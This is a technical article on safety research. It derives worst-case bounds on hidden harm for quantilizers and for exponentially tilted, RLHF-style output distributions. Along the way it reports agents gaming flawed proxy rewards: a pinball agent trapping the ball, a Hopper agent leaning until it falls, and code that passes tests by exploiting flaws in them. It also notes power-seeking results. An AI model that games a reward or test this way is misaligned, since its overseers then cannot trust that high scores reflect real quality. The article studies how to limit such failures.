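# Worst-case cost bounds for quantilizers and for exponentially tilted output distributions

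## Hidden costs, density ratios and the two ways of selecting outputs

A worst-case cost bound limits how much unmeasured harm an optimization method can add to a source of behavior that people already trust. This source is usually a probability distribution, such as one over the things a person might do in some situation or the answers a language model might give to a prompt. Optimization shifts probability toward outputs that score well on some measure. Because the measure never quite matches what people want, the shift can also make harmful outputs more common, and the bound limits how much more common they can become.

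There are two standard ways to shift the base distribution toward higher-scoring outputs. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, keeps only the top-scoring fraction of the distribution. Exponential tilting keeps every output but multiplies its probability by the exponential of its score. Quantilizers have a simple guarantee against hidden harm, but few people use them. Tilting describes, at least in theory, the result of training a chatbot on human preferences, but it is much less obvious whether it has a comparable guarantee.

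### The base distribution, the reward and the hidden cost

Call the trusted distribution the base distribution, and write p(y) for the probability it gives to an output y. Here an output is usually a language model's complete response to a prompt. Responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and averages are plain sums. (For continuous outputs, integrals take their place.)

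The reward r(y), the score used to choose among outputs, is a proxy. As *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explains, developers usually use a proxy because the judgment they would like to optimize, such as a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, costs too much to collect at scale. They instead optimize a cheap stand-in, such as another language model acting as judge.

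The hidden cost c(y) is the harm from output y that the proxy misses, and it is never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives an example from video pinball. It uses the in-game score as the reward and supposes that the designer objects only to trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. An agent trained on the score learned to do this. The hidden cost is proportional to the time the ball spends trapped.

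In the pinball example, the designer could have written down the cost c, but usually nobody can. The theory assumes only that the average of c under the base distribution is small. Carey makes this assumption about a teacher's demonstrations. If the instructions omit something important, the demonstrations should still reflect it, so their average hidden loss is at most some number k. For a language model, the corresponding evidence would be a record of testing or use in which serious harm was rare.

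The running example is a language model that produces a certain harmful output with probability one in a million. That output has a cost of 1, and every other output has a cost of 0. The average base cost is then 0.000001, and the expected cost under any other distribution is the probability of the harmful output under that distribution.

At a probability of one in a million, the harmful output is rare enough to escape most testing. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, a number chosen so that a behavior with probability one in 100,000 would still appear about 500 times. The harmful output would appear about 50 times in 50 million responses. It still matters because a released model answers far more prompts than its testers tried. At ten million responses a day, the model would produce the harmful output about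 ten times daily, or about a thousand times if selection made it a hundred times as likely.

### The change-of-measure inequality

Let s be the distribution over outputs after selection. The density ratio of an output is the probability that selection gives it divided by the probability that the base distribution gives it:

w(y) = s(y) / p(y)

A ratio of 5 means that selection made the output five times as likely. To find the expected cost after selection, multiply and divide each term by p(y):

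E_s[c] = Σ s(y) c(y) = Σ p(y) · (s(y)/p(y)) · c(y) = E_p[w · c]

The subscript on E is the distribution over which the average is taken. Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It turns an average under s, which we know nothing about yet, into a weighted average under p, where we know the typical cost is small.

Now let M be the largest density ratio over all outputs, the worst-case factor. Every w(y) is at most M and every c(y) is at least zero, so each term of the sum is at most M · p(y) · c(y), and therefore

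E_s[c] ≤ M · E_p[c]

In the running example, a rule with M = 100 produces the harmful output with probability at most 1 in 10,000. With M = 1,000,000 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. M is never below 1, because the probabilities in s sum to 1 and the density ratios therefore average to 1 under the base distribution. A rule that makes some outputs less likely must make others more likely.

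The derivation requires s to give probability only to outputs that p can produce. If s gives any probability to an output with p(y) = 0, the ratio for that output is infinite, and so is M. That output could have any cost without changing the base average. Carey proved the corresponding result that if a strategy takes even one action absent from the demonstrations, its performance has no lower bound.

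The bound also has a direct reading in terms of what people want. Suppose that each output has a true value v(y) on the same scale as the reward, and let the hidden cost be the amount by which the reward overrates the output, or zero if it does not: c(y) = max(0, r(y) − v(y)). Then v(y) is never below r(y) − c(y), and the expected true value after selection is at least

E_s[r] − M · E_p[c]

A high expected reward is good evidence of high true value as long as M times the average overrating is small. A selection rule that doubles the expected reward but multiplies M by a thousand may reduce the lower bound on true value.

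No argument from the same information can give a factor smaller than M. Suppose that three outputs have base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and that selection changes these to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The density ratios are about 0.56, 4.4 and 10, so M = 10. If we know only that the average base cost is 0.001, the third output could have a cost of 0.1 and the other two a cost of zero. The expected cost after selection would then be 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times the base figure. For any s, an adversary who chooses the cost function after seeing the selection rule can reach the factor M by giving the output y with the largest ratio a cost of E_p[c]/p(y) and every other output a cost of zero.

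Extra knowledge can improve on this. If the output with the largest ratio is extremely rare, the adversary has to give it an extremely large cost, and a person who can cap the worst possible harm can exclude that. But the adversary's choice is less artificial than it may look. Both selection rules give their highest density ratios to the outputs with the highest rewards, and those are the outputs where a flawed reward is most likely to be flattering something bad. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this point about picking the best of many samples, where errors at the tail of the response distribution can lead to responses that score well and perform poorly. (They also use the largest density ratio of a target policy, under the name of uniform coverage.)

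### Why the cost must have a floor

The inequality replaces w(y)c(y) with Mc(y), and that step fails when c(y) is negative, meaning that the output has a benefit that the reward doesn't measure. If costs can take either sign, the base average may be small only because enormous harms and benefits cancel, and selection can change their proportions so that they no longer do.

Any selection rule that differs from the base distribution makes some output a more likely and some output b less likely. If a has cost T/p(a), b has cost −T/p(b), and every other output has cost 0, the average cost under the base distribution is T − T = 0. After selection, the average is T · (w(a) − w(b)), which grows without limit as T grows, even if the ratios w(a) and w(b) are 1.01 and 0.99. Carey proved more generally that when the hidden part of the reward is unbounded in both directions, every strategy except the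 base distribution can do arbitrarily badly.

The floor does not have to be at zero. If no output has a cost below −b, then c + b is never negative, the inequality applies to it, and subtracting b again gives

E_s[c] ≤ M · E_p[c] + (M − 1) · b

Carey states the quantilizer's guarantee in an equivalent form. The additional term can be large. With M = 100 and an unrecorded benefit of at most 1, it is 99, however small the average base cost is. An upper bound on the cost can't replace a lower bound. With only an upper bound, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base distribution or maximizing the reward outright, and no compromise between the two does better.

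Counting only harms, or only overrating, makes the cost non-negative by definition, but harms then no longer cancel against benefits, so the average cost under the base distribution may be large. MIRI noted that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. The inequality still holds in such a setting, but the bound is too high to be of much use, even if it is only a modest multiple of the base average.

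### Keeping the top fraction, or tilting by the reward

A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs by reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from the base distribution restricted to that set. With q = 0.01, the result is a random draw from the top 1% of the base distribution's outputs. Selection does not change the relative probabilities of outputs within the set. The worst-case factor is at most 1/q, so the 0.01-quantilizer produces the harmful output of the running example with probability at most 1 in 10,000 per response. At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the full base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero, it approaches plain maximization over the outputs that the base distribution can produce.

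Tilting has no cutoff. It multiplies each base probability by exp(βr(y)) and then rescales, so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

s(y) = p(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(βr)]

The inverse temperature β sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0, the tilted distribution equals the base distribution. As β grows, probability moves toward high-reward outputs, and if the reward has a maximum, the distribution concentrates on the outputs that attain it. The normalizer Z is the average of exp(βr) under the base distribution. Tilting makes low-reward outputs rare but never impossible, whereas a quantilizer excludes them.

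The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice of weight. It comes from an optimization problem whose other ingredient is the KL divergence, the average log density ratio under the selected distribution:

KL(s‖p) = Σ s(y) log(s(y)/p(y))

This is zero when s and p are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose that a developer wants a high expected reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, and so looks for the s that maximizes

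E_s[r] − (1/β) · KL(s‖p)

If t is the tilted distribution, substituting its formula into KL(s‖t) and rearranging shows that the objective equals (1/β) · (log Z − KL(s‖t)). Only KL(s‖t) depends on s, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when s = t, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

That objective is the standard one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of a language model's outputs and then train the language model to score well on it. Dandapanthula and colleagues note that direct preference optimization, which trains on people's comparisons of outputs without a separate reward model, has the same objective in the idealized case of unlimited data. Real training only approximates the optimum, and they present the tilt as a simplifying assumption. The objective includes a penalty because the reward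 model is unreliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as keeping the trained model close to the distribution on which the reward model learned, where the reward model's errors are ideally small. But the penalty is on the KL divergence, which is an average of log ratios, while the cost inequality depends on the largest ratio.

Tilted distributions also arise outside of training against a reward. Xun and colleagues survey methods that sample from targets of the form p(y)φ(y)/Z, where p is the base distribution and φ is any non-negative weight. Some of these methods fine-tune the model toward the target. Others, such as sequential Monte Carlo with learned "twist" functions, reweight the model's next-token probabilities during generation. If φ is 1 for responses that show some behavior and 0 for the rest, the target is the posterior,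 meaning the base distribution conditioned on that behavior. If φ = exp(βr), the target is the exponentially tilted distribution. A quantilizer also has this form, apart from ties at the cutoff, with φ equal to 1 on the top fraction of outputs and 0 on the rest.

Papers in this area use β in two ways. Dandapanthula and colleagues use it for the strength of the tilt, as here, and so do Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. Huang and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues use it for the weight on the KL penalty, which is the reciprocal of the tilt strength. Their tilt is exp(r/β), so a β of 0.1 in their papers corresponds to 10 here, and small values of their β mean strong optimization.

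In a toy model from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the base distribution nearly always gives a good output but, with a small probability, gives one of several bad ones, which the judge mistakenly scores higher. Suppose that probability is one in a million, as in the running example, and the judge scores bad outputs 1 and the good output 0, when their true values are −1 and 0. The judge's mean squared error on samples from the base distribution is then only 0.000004. But when β is about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, half of the tilted distribution's outputs are bad, and the density ratio of a bad output is about 500,000.

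Choosing q for a quantilizer also limits M. In a distribution tilted with parameter β, the density ratio of an output y is exp(βr(y))/Z, so M depends not only on β but also on how high the reward can go and, through Z, on every other output the base distribution could produce.

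## The quantilizer and its 1/q bound

With a quantilizer, the developer chooses the worst-case factor in advance. Setting q to 0.01 caps every density ratio at 100, for any reward function and base distribution. *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (Taylor, AAAI workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2016) presents the quantilizer as an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gave the example of a maximizer that trades stocks to make money without regard for whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer would instead pick at random among the more profitable of the trades that a person might plausibly make.

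### The threshold and the outputs tied at it

Write P(r > m) for the base probability that an output's reward is above m. The threshold m is the smallest number for which P(r > m) is at most q. (When q = 1, take m to be the lowest reward.) The quantilizer gives each output the probability

- p(y)/q if r(y) > m
- f · p(y)/q if r(y) = m
- 0 if r(y) < m

where f = (q − P(r > m)) / P(r = m). The outputs above the threshold usually fall a little short of a total base probability of q, and f is the fraction of the tied outputs' probability that makes up the difference.

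Here is a 0.1-quantilizer on four outputs:

| Output | Reward | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Output A has a base probability of only 0.04, and including all of B and C would bring the total to 0.19, so the threshold is 8. The 0.06 still needed to reach 0.1 is 40% of B and C's combined probability of 0.15, so f is 0.4.

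*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits ties this way, in proportion to base probability. Taylor's 2016 paper and Carey instead put tied outputs in an arbitrary order. If B comes before C, Carey's definition gives B a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.1. If C comes first, C gets 0.6 and B gets 0. The expected reward is 8.8 in every case, but the hidden cost may differ. If B is the harmful output, its probability is 0.2 with the proportional split, 0.5 when B comes first, and 0 when C comes first.

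Ties matter more when the reward is coarse. Suppose code gets a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and 30% of the base distribution's outputs pass. The 0.1-quantilizer with proportional sharing samples from all the passing outputs, and its worst-case factor is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Any q below 0.3 gives the same distribution. Breaking ties in an arbitrary order might keep only a third of the passing outputs and make each of them ten times as likely, with no gain in reward.

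### Proof of the cap and of Taylor's cost theorem

Outputs above the threshold have a density ratio of exactly 1/q, and outputs below it have a ratio of zero. Tied outputs have a ratio of f/q, so the cap holds if f is at most 1. This condition holds because the outputs at or above the threshold always have a total base probability of at least q. If the total were smaller, we could lower m to just below the tied reward and the outputs above it would still total no more than q, but m is already the smallest number with that property.

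The change-of-measure inequality then gives Taylor's theorem. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, every non-negative cost satisfies

E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c] / q

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

There is a shorter route to the same result. Because no ratio exceeds 1/q, we can split the base distribution into two parts: with probability q it draws from Q, and with probability 1 − q it draws from whatever is left over. Its average cost is therefore

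E_p[c] = q · E_Q[c] + (1 − q) · E_rest[c]

The last term cannot be negative, so E_p[c] is at least q · E_Q[c]. Sampling from the base distribution amounts to sampling from the 0.01-quantilizer one time in a hundred, so if the quantilizer's outputs were disastrous, they would raise the base distribution's average cost. The bound is exact when the leftover part has zero expected cost, so that all the harm lies in the top fraction.

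MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that an agent might build a maximizer and hand it the task, since that would be good enough too. The 1/q bound limits how often a quantilizer does this. If a person would do it one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most one time in ten million.

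The theorem covers a single choice. Quantilizing several choices separately gives a weaker guarantee because the factors can multiply. For example, two 0.1-quantilizers in a row can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution.

### Why no other rule with the same cap earns more reward

Many rules keep every density ratio at or below 1/q, including imitating the base distribution, which makes every ratio 1. The quantilizer has the highest expected reward among these rules. Taylor put this result in the title of a 2015 post, *Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint*, listed on GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page.

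The "conservative cost constraint" is the requirement that expected cost be at most 1/q times the base average for every non-negative cost function. That is the same as a cap on density ratios. The change-of-measure inequality shows that the cap is enough. It is also necessary, because an adversary can put all the cost on the output with the largest ratio. The problem is therefore to choose s so as to

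maximize Σ s(y) r(y), subject to Σ s(y) = 1 and 0 ≤ s(y) ≤ p(y)/q

This is the fractional knapsack problem from computer science, in which you fill a container of fixed capacity with powders, each in limited supply and worth a different amount per kilogram. The best method is to pour in all of the most valuable powder, then all of the next, and so on until the container is full. Here the capacity is one unit of probability, the supply of output y is p(y)/q, and its value per unit is r(y). Filling the container from highest reward to lowest gives the quantilizer.

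To check that this greedy method is optimal, let s be any other distribution that respects the cap. Then

E_Q[r] − E_s[r] = Σ (Q(y) − s(y)) · r(y) = Σ (Q(y) − s(y)) · (r(y) − m)

Subtracting m changes nothing, because Q and s both sum to 1. Now consider each term of the last sum:

- Above the threshold, Q(y) is already at the cap, so s(y) cannot exceed it. Neither factor is negative, so neither is the product.
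- Below the threshold, Q(y) is zero, so the first factor is zero or negative. The second is negative, and the product is again at least zero.
- At the threshold, the second factor is zero.

The sum is therefore at least zero, so the reward of s is no higher than the quantilizer's. A distribution can match the quantilizer's reward only if it differs from the quantilizer at most in how it divides probability among tied outputs.

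If an exponentially tilted distribution has a worst-case factor of M, the quantilizer with q = 1/M has the same bound on hidden cost and at least as much expected reward.

The result assumes that nothing is known about the cost except that it is non-negative and has a low average under the base distribution. A developer who knows more can do better. For example, if the highest-scoring 0.1% of responses exploit a known bug in the reward model, the developer should exclude them, but a quantilizer will not. One 2023 question in GreaterWrong's index is why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. Without specific knowledge of where the harm is, cutting off the top gives up reward and gains nothing in the worst case, because the harm could equally be in the outputs that remain.

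Some compromises between imitation and optimization far exceed the cap on the density ratio. Suppose an agent scores each output by its reward plus a bonus for being likely under the base distribution, and always returns the output with the highest total. The agent puts all its probability on one output y, so that output's density ratio is 1/p(y). Even an ordinary long response from a language model usually has a probability far below one in a billion. Carey points out that in a continuous action space each single action has probability zero, so such a rule has no lower bound on its performance. Carey wrote in 2019 that the published methods for combining imitation with optimization all used weighted sums of the two objectives and could incur arbitrarily severe losses when the reward was wrong. Tilting avoids this particular failure because the KL penalty applies to the whole distribution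 and discourages putting all the probability on one output.

### Choosing q

A smaller q gives a higher expected reward and a weaker bound. Suppose that the reward overrates outputs by at most k on average under the base distribution. The expected true value of the quantilizer's output is then at least

E_Q[r] − k/q

If the base distribution's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k = 0.005, the top fraction q has an average reward of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 0.495, and a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.90. A 0.01-quantilizer guarantees only 0.495, because the larger allowance for hidden cost cancels its entire gain in average reward over imitation. At q = 0.001, the guarantee is about −4.

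The best q is where the threshold reward equals the guaranteed value. Widening the top fraction adds outputs with rewards just below the threshold, which raises the guarantee while those rewards are above the current guaranteed value and lowers it once they are below. In the example, both values are 0.90 at q = 0.1. If k were 0.5 or more, widening would raise the guarantee all the way to q = 1, so plain imitation would have the best guarantee.

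No other kind of rule can guarantee more than the best quantilizer. A rule with worst-case factor M guarantees its expected reward minus M · k. For the quantilizer with q = 1/M, the amount subtracted is the same and the expected reward is at least as high.

But k is usually a guess. A developer who thought k was 0.00005 would choose q = 0.01 and expect a guarantee of 0.99. If k were actually 0.005, the guarantee would be 0.495, no better than imitation.

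The choice of base distribution matters at least as much, and MIRI lists this dependence among the method's main limits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a result for quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over all available outcomes. If one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, these quantilizers favor the larger set under most utility functions, just as maximizers do. The paper treats this as a simple model of power-seeking, since a more powerful agent can reach more outcomes. Taylor's bound still holds, but it compares the quantilizer with an agent that acts completely at random, which no one has reason to trust.

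### When the reward can also miss benefits

Taylor's theorem assumes that the reward omits only harms. Carey asked how much of the theorem still holds when the reward can also omit benefits. Carey's robust reward problem has a set of actions, an explicit reward, a set of possible implicit rewards, and a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as the base distribution. True performance is the explicit reward plus the implicit reward, so a hidden cost is a negative implicit reward. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The agent commits to a strategy, and the strategy's guarantee is its performance under the worst implicit reward for which the demonstrations are k-adequate.

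Suppose that no action has an implicit reward above some ceiling. Carey writes c for this ceiling, which is a fixed number and not the hidden cost function. The earlier bound for costs with a floor below zero, with a worst-case factor of 1/q, then guarantees a q-quantilizer an expected true performance of at least

E_Q[r] − k/q − (1 − q) · c/q

With c = 0, this is Taylor's guarantee. When c is positive, benefits in the discarded outputs can offset harm in the top fraction, so the base average doesn't reveal that harm. In the example with evenly spread rewards, when c is 0.1 and each output in the bottom 90% has a hidden benefit of 0.1, the top 10% can have an average hidden harm of 0.95 while the base average stays at −0.005. The 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee then falls from 0.90 to zero. Carey proves that the best rule is still a quantilizer, but here it has to be much milder, with q at about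 0.46 and a guarantee of 0.64.

The answer changes if the hidden harm is bounded but the hidden benefit is not. Let c now be the largest possible harm from any one action. Maximizing the reward guarantees the maximum reward minus c, and imitation guarantees the base distribution's average reward minus k. A quantilizer with q below 1 guarantees E_Q[r] − c, which is never better than the maximizer's guarantee. This is because an adversary can give every output in the top fraction the full harm c, and offset this in the base average with large benefits in the outputs that the quantilizer excludes. In the example, if c is 0.2, the maximizer guarantees 0.8, the 0.1-quantilizer 0.75 and the imitator 0.495. If c is 1, the guarantees are 0, −0.05 and 0.495.

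Carey's proof for all other strategies splits them in a similar way. If λ is the smallest density ratio between the strategy and the base distribution, the strategy imitates the base distribution with probability λ and otherwise follows a second strategy that never produces the output with that ratio. An adversary can assign unlimited benefit to that output and the full harm to everything the second strategy does. The original strategy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the imitator's and the maximizer's guarantees, so it cannot exceed the better of the two.

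When implicit rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitation keeps a guarantee.

All of this applies to tilting too, because a tilted distribution differs from the base distribution whenever β is positive and the reward is not constant. Tilting never excludes an output, but the share of a tilted distribution that matches the base can be very small. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 5, the smallest ratio of tilted to base density is about 0.034, so the tilted distribution is a mixture with about 3% weight on the base distribution and 97% on a different one.

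Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a guarantee for tilted models that also depends on a nonnegative quantity. They consider a developer who uses expert labels on a sample of outputs to correct an imperfect judge, then trains against the corrected judge. The shortfall compared with training on the true reward is at most the product of β/2, the largest density ratio between tilted distributions and the distribution that supplied the labeled sample, and the variance of the corrected judge's error. Variance is an average of squares, so overrating some outputs cannot cancel underrating others.

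### Carey's experiments

Carey also tried quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that was known to be flawed.

In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and loses a point for every time step, so the true goal is to reach the finish quickly. The proxy rewards the car for being far to the right, and an agent that maximized the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns true reward for staying up and moving forward, but the proxy rewards its average forward lean. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. The third task was the video pinball game with the hidden penalty for trapping the ball.

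The demonstrations were 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 games of pinball, all played by people. Carey ranked them by proxy reward, kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and trained a neural network to imitate those. For comparison, Carey also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent on the proxy.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than the imitator, but the milder quantilizers did not. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

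This is nearly the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Pinball was the only task in which the quantilizer had a guarantee, because the hidden part of the reward was never positive there, while in the other two tasks it was unbounded in both directions. In the human demonstrations for Hopper, leaning forward was correlated with good performance, so the top 1% by lean were better demonstrations to imitate. That may be enough to explain why the quantilizer did well on Hopper. The proxy failed only when the maximizer went far beyond anything the demonstrators did.

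The pinball result is weak evidence against the theorem's usefulness because the trained networks were not exact quantilizers. Carey notes that the networks were trained only on samples from the base distribution and only approximated the target. A network that copies demonstrations imperfectly can take actions that no demonstrator would take, so its density ratios may exceed 1/q. The samples were also small, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. The pinball networks' in-game scores did not clearly rise as q fell, so the selection may have had little effect on how they played.

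### When high reward comes only with high cost

In Hopper, many of the demonstrations with a high proxy reward were also good by the true measure. But a proxy reward might be so poor that only harmful outputs score well. If every output in the top 1% is harmful, a 0.01-quantilizer does harm every time, which looks like a serious objection to the method.

Taylor's theorem already covers this case. If the whole top 1% is harmful, then at least 1% of the base distribution's outputs are harmful, and the quantilizer's rate of harmful outputs is at most 100 times the base rate. A developer with good evidence that only one in a million base outputs is harmful can rule this case out, because at most one in ten thousand of the 0.01-quantilizer's outputs can then be harmful. The objection matters when q is close to or below the base rate of harm. With q at one in a million, all of the quantilizer's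 outputs could be harmful.

A quantilizer can also have a low cost without being useful. If the harmless outputs all have mediocre rewards, a large q gives mediocre results and a small q mostly selects harmful outputs. Quantilization works best when a fair number of outputs score well and only a few of these, perhaps the highest-scoring, are harmful.

One proposed remedy is to keep every output whose reward is close to the maximum, instead of a fixed fraction of the base distribution. This avoids mediocre outputs, but the designer no longer sets the bound directly. The worst-case factor becomes 1 divided by the total base probability of the outputs kept, so if that probability is one in a million, the factor is a million.

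A designer can prevent this by capping the reward at a level that ordinary outputs often reach. For example, an agent that is rewarded for making one paperclip, but not for making a second, can succeed in many ordinary ways, and all the successful outputs tie for the highest reward. If those outputs make up 5% of the base distribution and the quantilizer divides probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities, the worst-case factor cannot exceed 20, however small q is.

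## Tilting by a reward with a known maximum

When the reward has a maximum, exponential tilting has a finite worst-case factor, as a quantilizer does, but β alone does not determine it.

### The exact factor and the equivalent q

An output's density ratio under the tilt is exp(βr(y))/Z, which rises with its reward. The outputs with the highest reward, r_max, therefore have the largest ratio:

M = exp(β r_max) / Z

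Since Z is the base average of exp(βr), turning the fraction over gives

1/M = E_p[exp(−β(r_max − r))]

This is the equivalent q, the q of the quantilizer with the same worst-case factor. Each output contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far its reward falls short of the maximum. The contribution is 1 for an output at the maximum, about 0.37 for one that falls short by 1/β, and about 0.007 for one that falls short by 5/β. If most base outputs fall short by much less than 1/β, the equivalent q is near 1 and tilting changes little.

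The equivalent q is the overall acceptance rate of a rejection sampler. The sampler draws an output y from the base distribution, accepts it with probability exp(−β(r_max − r(y))), and otherwise discards it and draws again. A single draw produces y and accepts it with probability p(y) · exp(−β(r_max − r(y))), and dividing this by the overall acceptance rate gives the tilted distribution. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) uses this procedure as the basis for a faster method of choosing among language model outputs.

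The overall acceptance rate is 1/M. Rejection sampling also works for a quantilizer if it accepts only draws that pass the cutoff, and the acceptance rate is then q. With either rule, if one base draw in a hundred is accepted, the expected cost is at most 100 times the base average.

### Ceilings on the factor

The exact formula needs the whole distribution of rewards, but cruder information is enough for an upper limit. The exponential function is convex, so an average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The equivalent q is therefore at least exp(−β(r_max − E_p[r])). The mean reward cannot be lower than the lowest reward, which gives the chain

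M ≤ exp(β(r_max − E_p[r])) ≤ exp(βR)

The middle expression depends on the gap between the highest possible reward and the average reward. The expression on the right depends only on the reward range, and it holds for every base distribution. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) state this limit for language models in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* and call M the coverage coefficient.

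Another ceiling comes from the outputs that attain the maximum. Let a be their total base probability. They contribute a to the equivalent q whatever β is, so

M ≤ 1/a

Tilting multiplies the probability of each of these outputs by the same factor M. Their total probability cannot exceed 1, so M is at most 1/a. As β grows, the tilted distribution concentrates on these outputs and M approaches 1/a. Aminian and colleagues treat 1/a as a measure of the base distribution's quality, since a small value means the base distribution often produces the best outputs.

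A small example from *ExpBoN* shows how far apart these limits can be. Three outputs have base probabilities of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75 and rewards of 0.820, 0.164 and 0.016. With β = 2, the equivalent q is 0.254, so M is 3.94. The limit from the mean reward is 4.34, the limit from the range is 4.99, and the limit 1/a is 20.

### Pass/fail rewards

Suppose that an output either passes a test or fails it, with rewards that differ by R, and that the base distribution passes with probability a. The average then has only two terms:

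M = 1 / (a + (1 − a) · exp(−βR))

With βR = 5, the range ceiling is exp(5), or about 148. The actual factor depends heavily on the pass rate:

| Base pass rate a | Worst-case factor M | 1/a | Pass rate after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 10 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 0.001 | 129 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 0.000001 | 148 | 1,000,000 | 0.015% |

When passing is common, a dominates the denominator and M is close to 1/a. When passing is rare, exp(−βR) dominates and M is close to the range ceiling. For a pass/fail reward, M is always at least half of the smaller of these two ceilings, so together they are nearly as informative as the exact formula.

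The exponential ceiling is therefore realistic whenever the top-scoring outputs are rare. In the running example, if the harmful output is the only one that passes, its probability rises from one in a million to 148 in a million at βR = 5. Dandapanthula and colleagues' toy model is another such case, with βR of about 13.8.

With only two reward levels, the tilt is itself a quantilizer, with q = 1/M and probability divided among tied outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. This quantilizer gives every passing output a ratio of M and keeps a fraction f = (q − a)/(1 − a) of the failing outputs' probability. Substituting the formula for M gives f = exp(−βR), which is also the tilt's acceptance probability for a failing output. For code that either passes its tests or doesn't, tilting therefore has the same guarantee and expected reward as the quantilizer.

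Neither rule changes the mix of outputs within the passing set. If 30% of programs pass and 1% of all programs pass only by exploiting a flaw in the tests, then one passing program in thirty is an exploit at every value of β. Exploits can become at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as common as before. If the problem were so hard that genuine solutions almost never appeared, the same 1% would be nearly all of the passing programs, and strong tilting would make nearly every output an exploit.

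### Where the two rules put the extra probability

With more than two reward levels, the quantilizer and the tilt differ. A quantilizer gives every output above its threshold the same ratio, 1/q. The tilt gives the best outputs a ratio of M, and the ratio falls smoothly as reward decreases, halving with each drop of 0.69/β. The ratio is 1 at a reward of (log Z)/β, and outputs with lower rewards become less likely. By Jensen's inequality, (log Z)/β is at least the mean reward, so tilting never makes an output with the mean reward more likely.

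In the three-output example, the quantilizer has the same worst-case factor as the tilt with β = 2 and nearly the same expected reward as the tilt with β = 2.77.

| Reward | Base probability | Ratio, tilt with β = 2 | Ratio, quantilizer with q = 0.254 | Ratio, tilt with β = 2.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.820 | 0.05 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 6.1 |
| 0.164 | 0.20 | 1.06 | 3.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
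| Expected reward | 0.086 | 0.206 | 0.291 | 0.291 |

At equal M, the quantilizer has the advantage when we know only the cost's average under the base distribution. If we also know which outputs have high costs, the tilted distribution can have the advantage instead.

If harm becomes more common as the reward rises, or at least no less common, then at equal M the tilt's expected cost is no higher than the quantilizer's. The proof is the fractional-knapsack argument with the cost in place of the reward. The quantilizer puts as much probability as the cap allows on the highest-ranked outputs, which here are also the most harmful. If harm becomes less common as the reward rises, the same argument shows that the quantilizer has the lowest expected cost of any rule with that cap. This happens when the reward already penalizes most bad outputs, but not severely enough. The quantilizer discards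 them, while the tilt keeps some, because its ratio never falls below exp(−βR).

A developer may also know that the harmful outputs never score above some level r₀. The change-of-measure inequality then needs only the largest ratio among outputs up to that level, and the tilt's factor improves to

M · exp(−β(r_max − r₀))

Harmful outputs that score at least 2.3/β below the maximum have a factor of at most M/10. A quantilizer's factor instead drops abruptly, from 1/q for harmful outputs above the threshold to zero for those below it.

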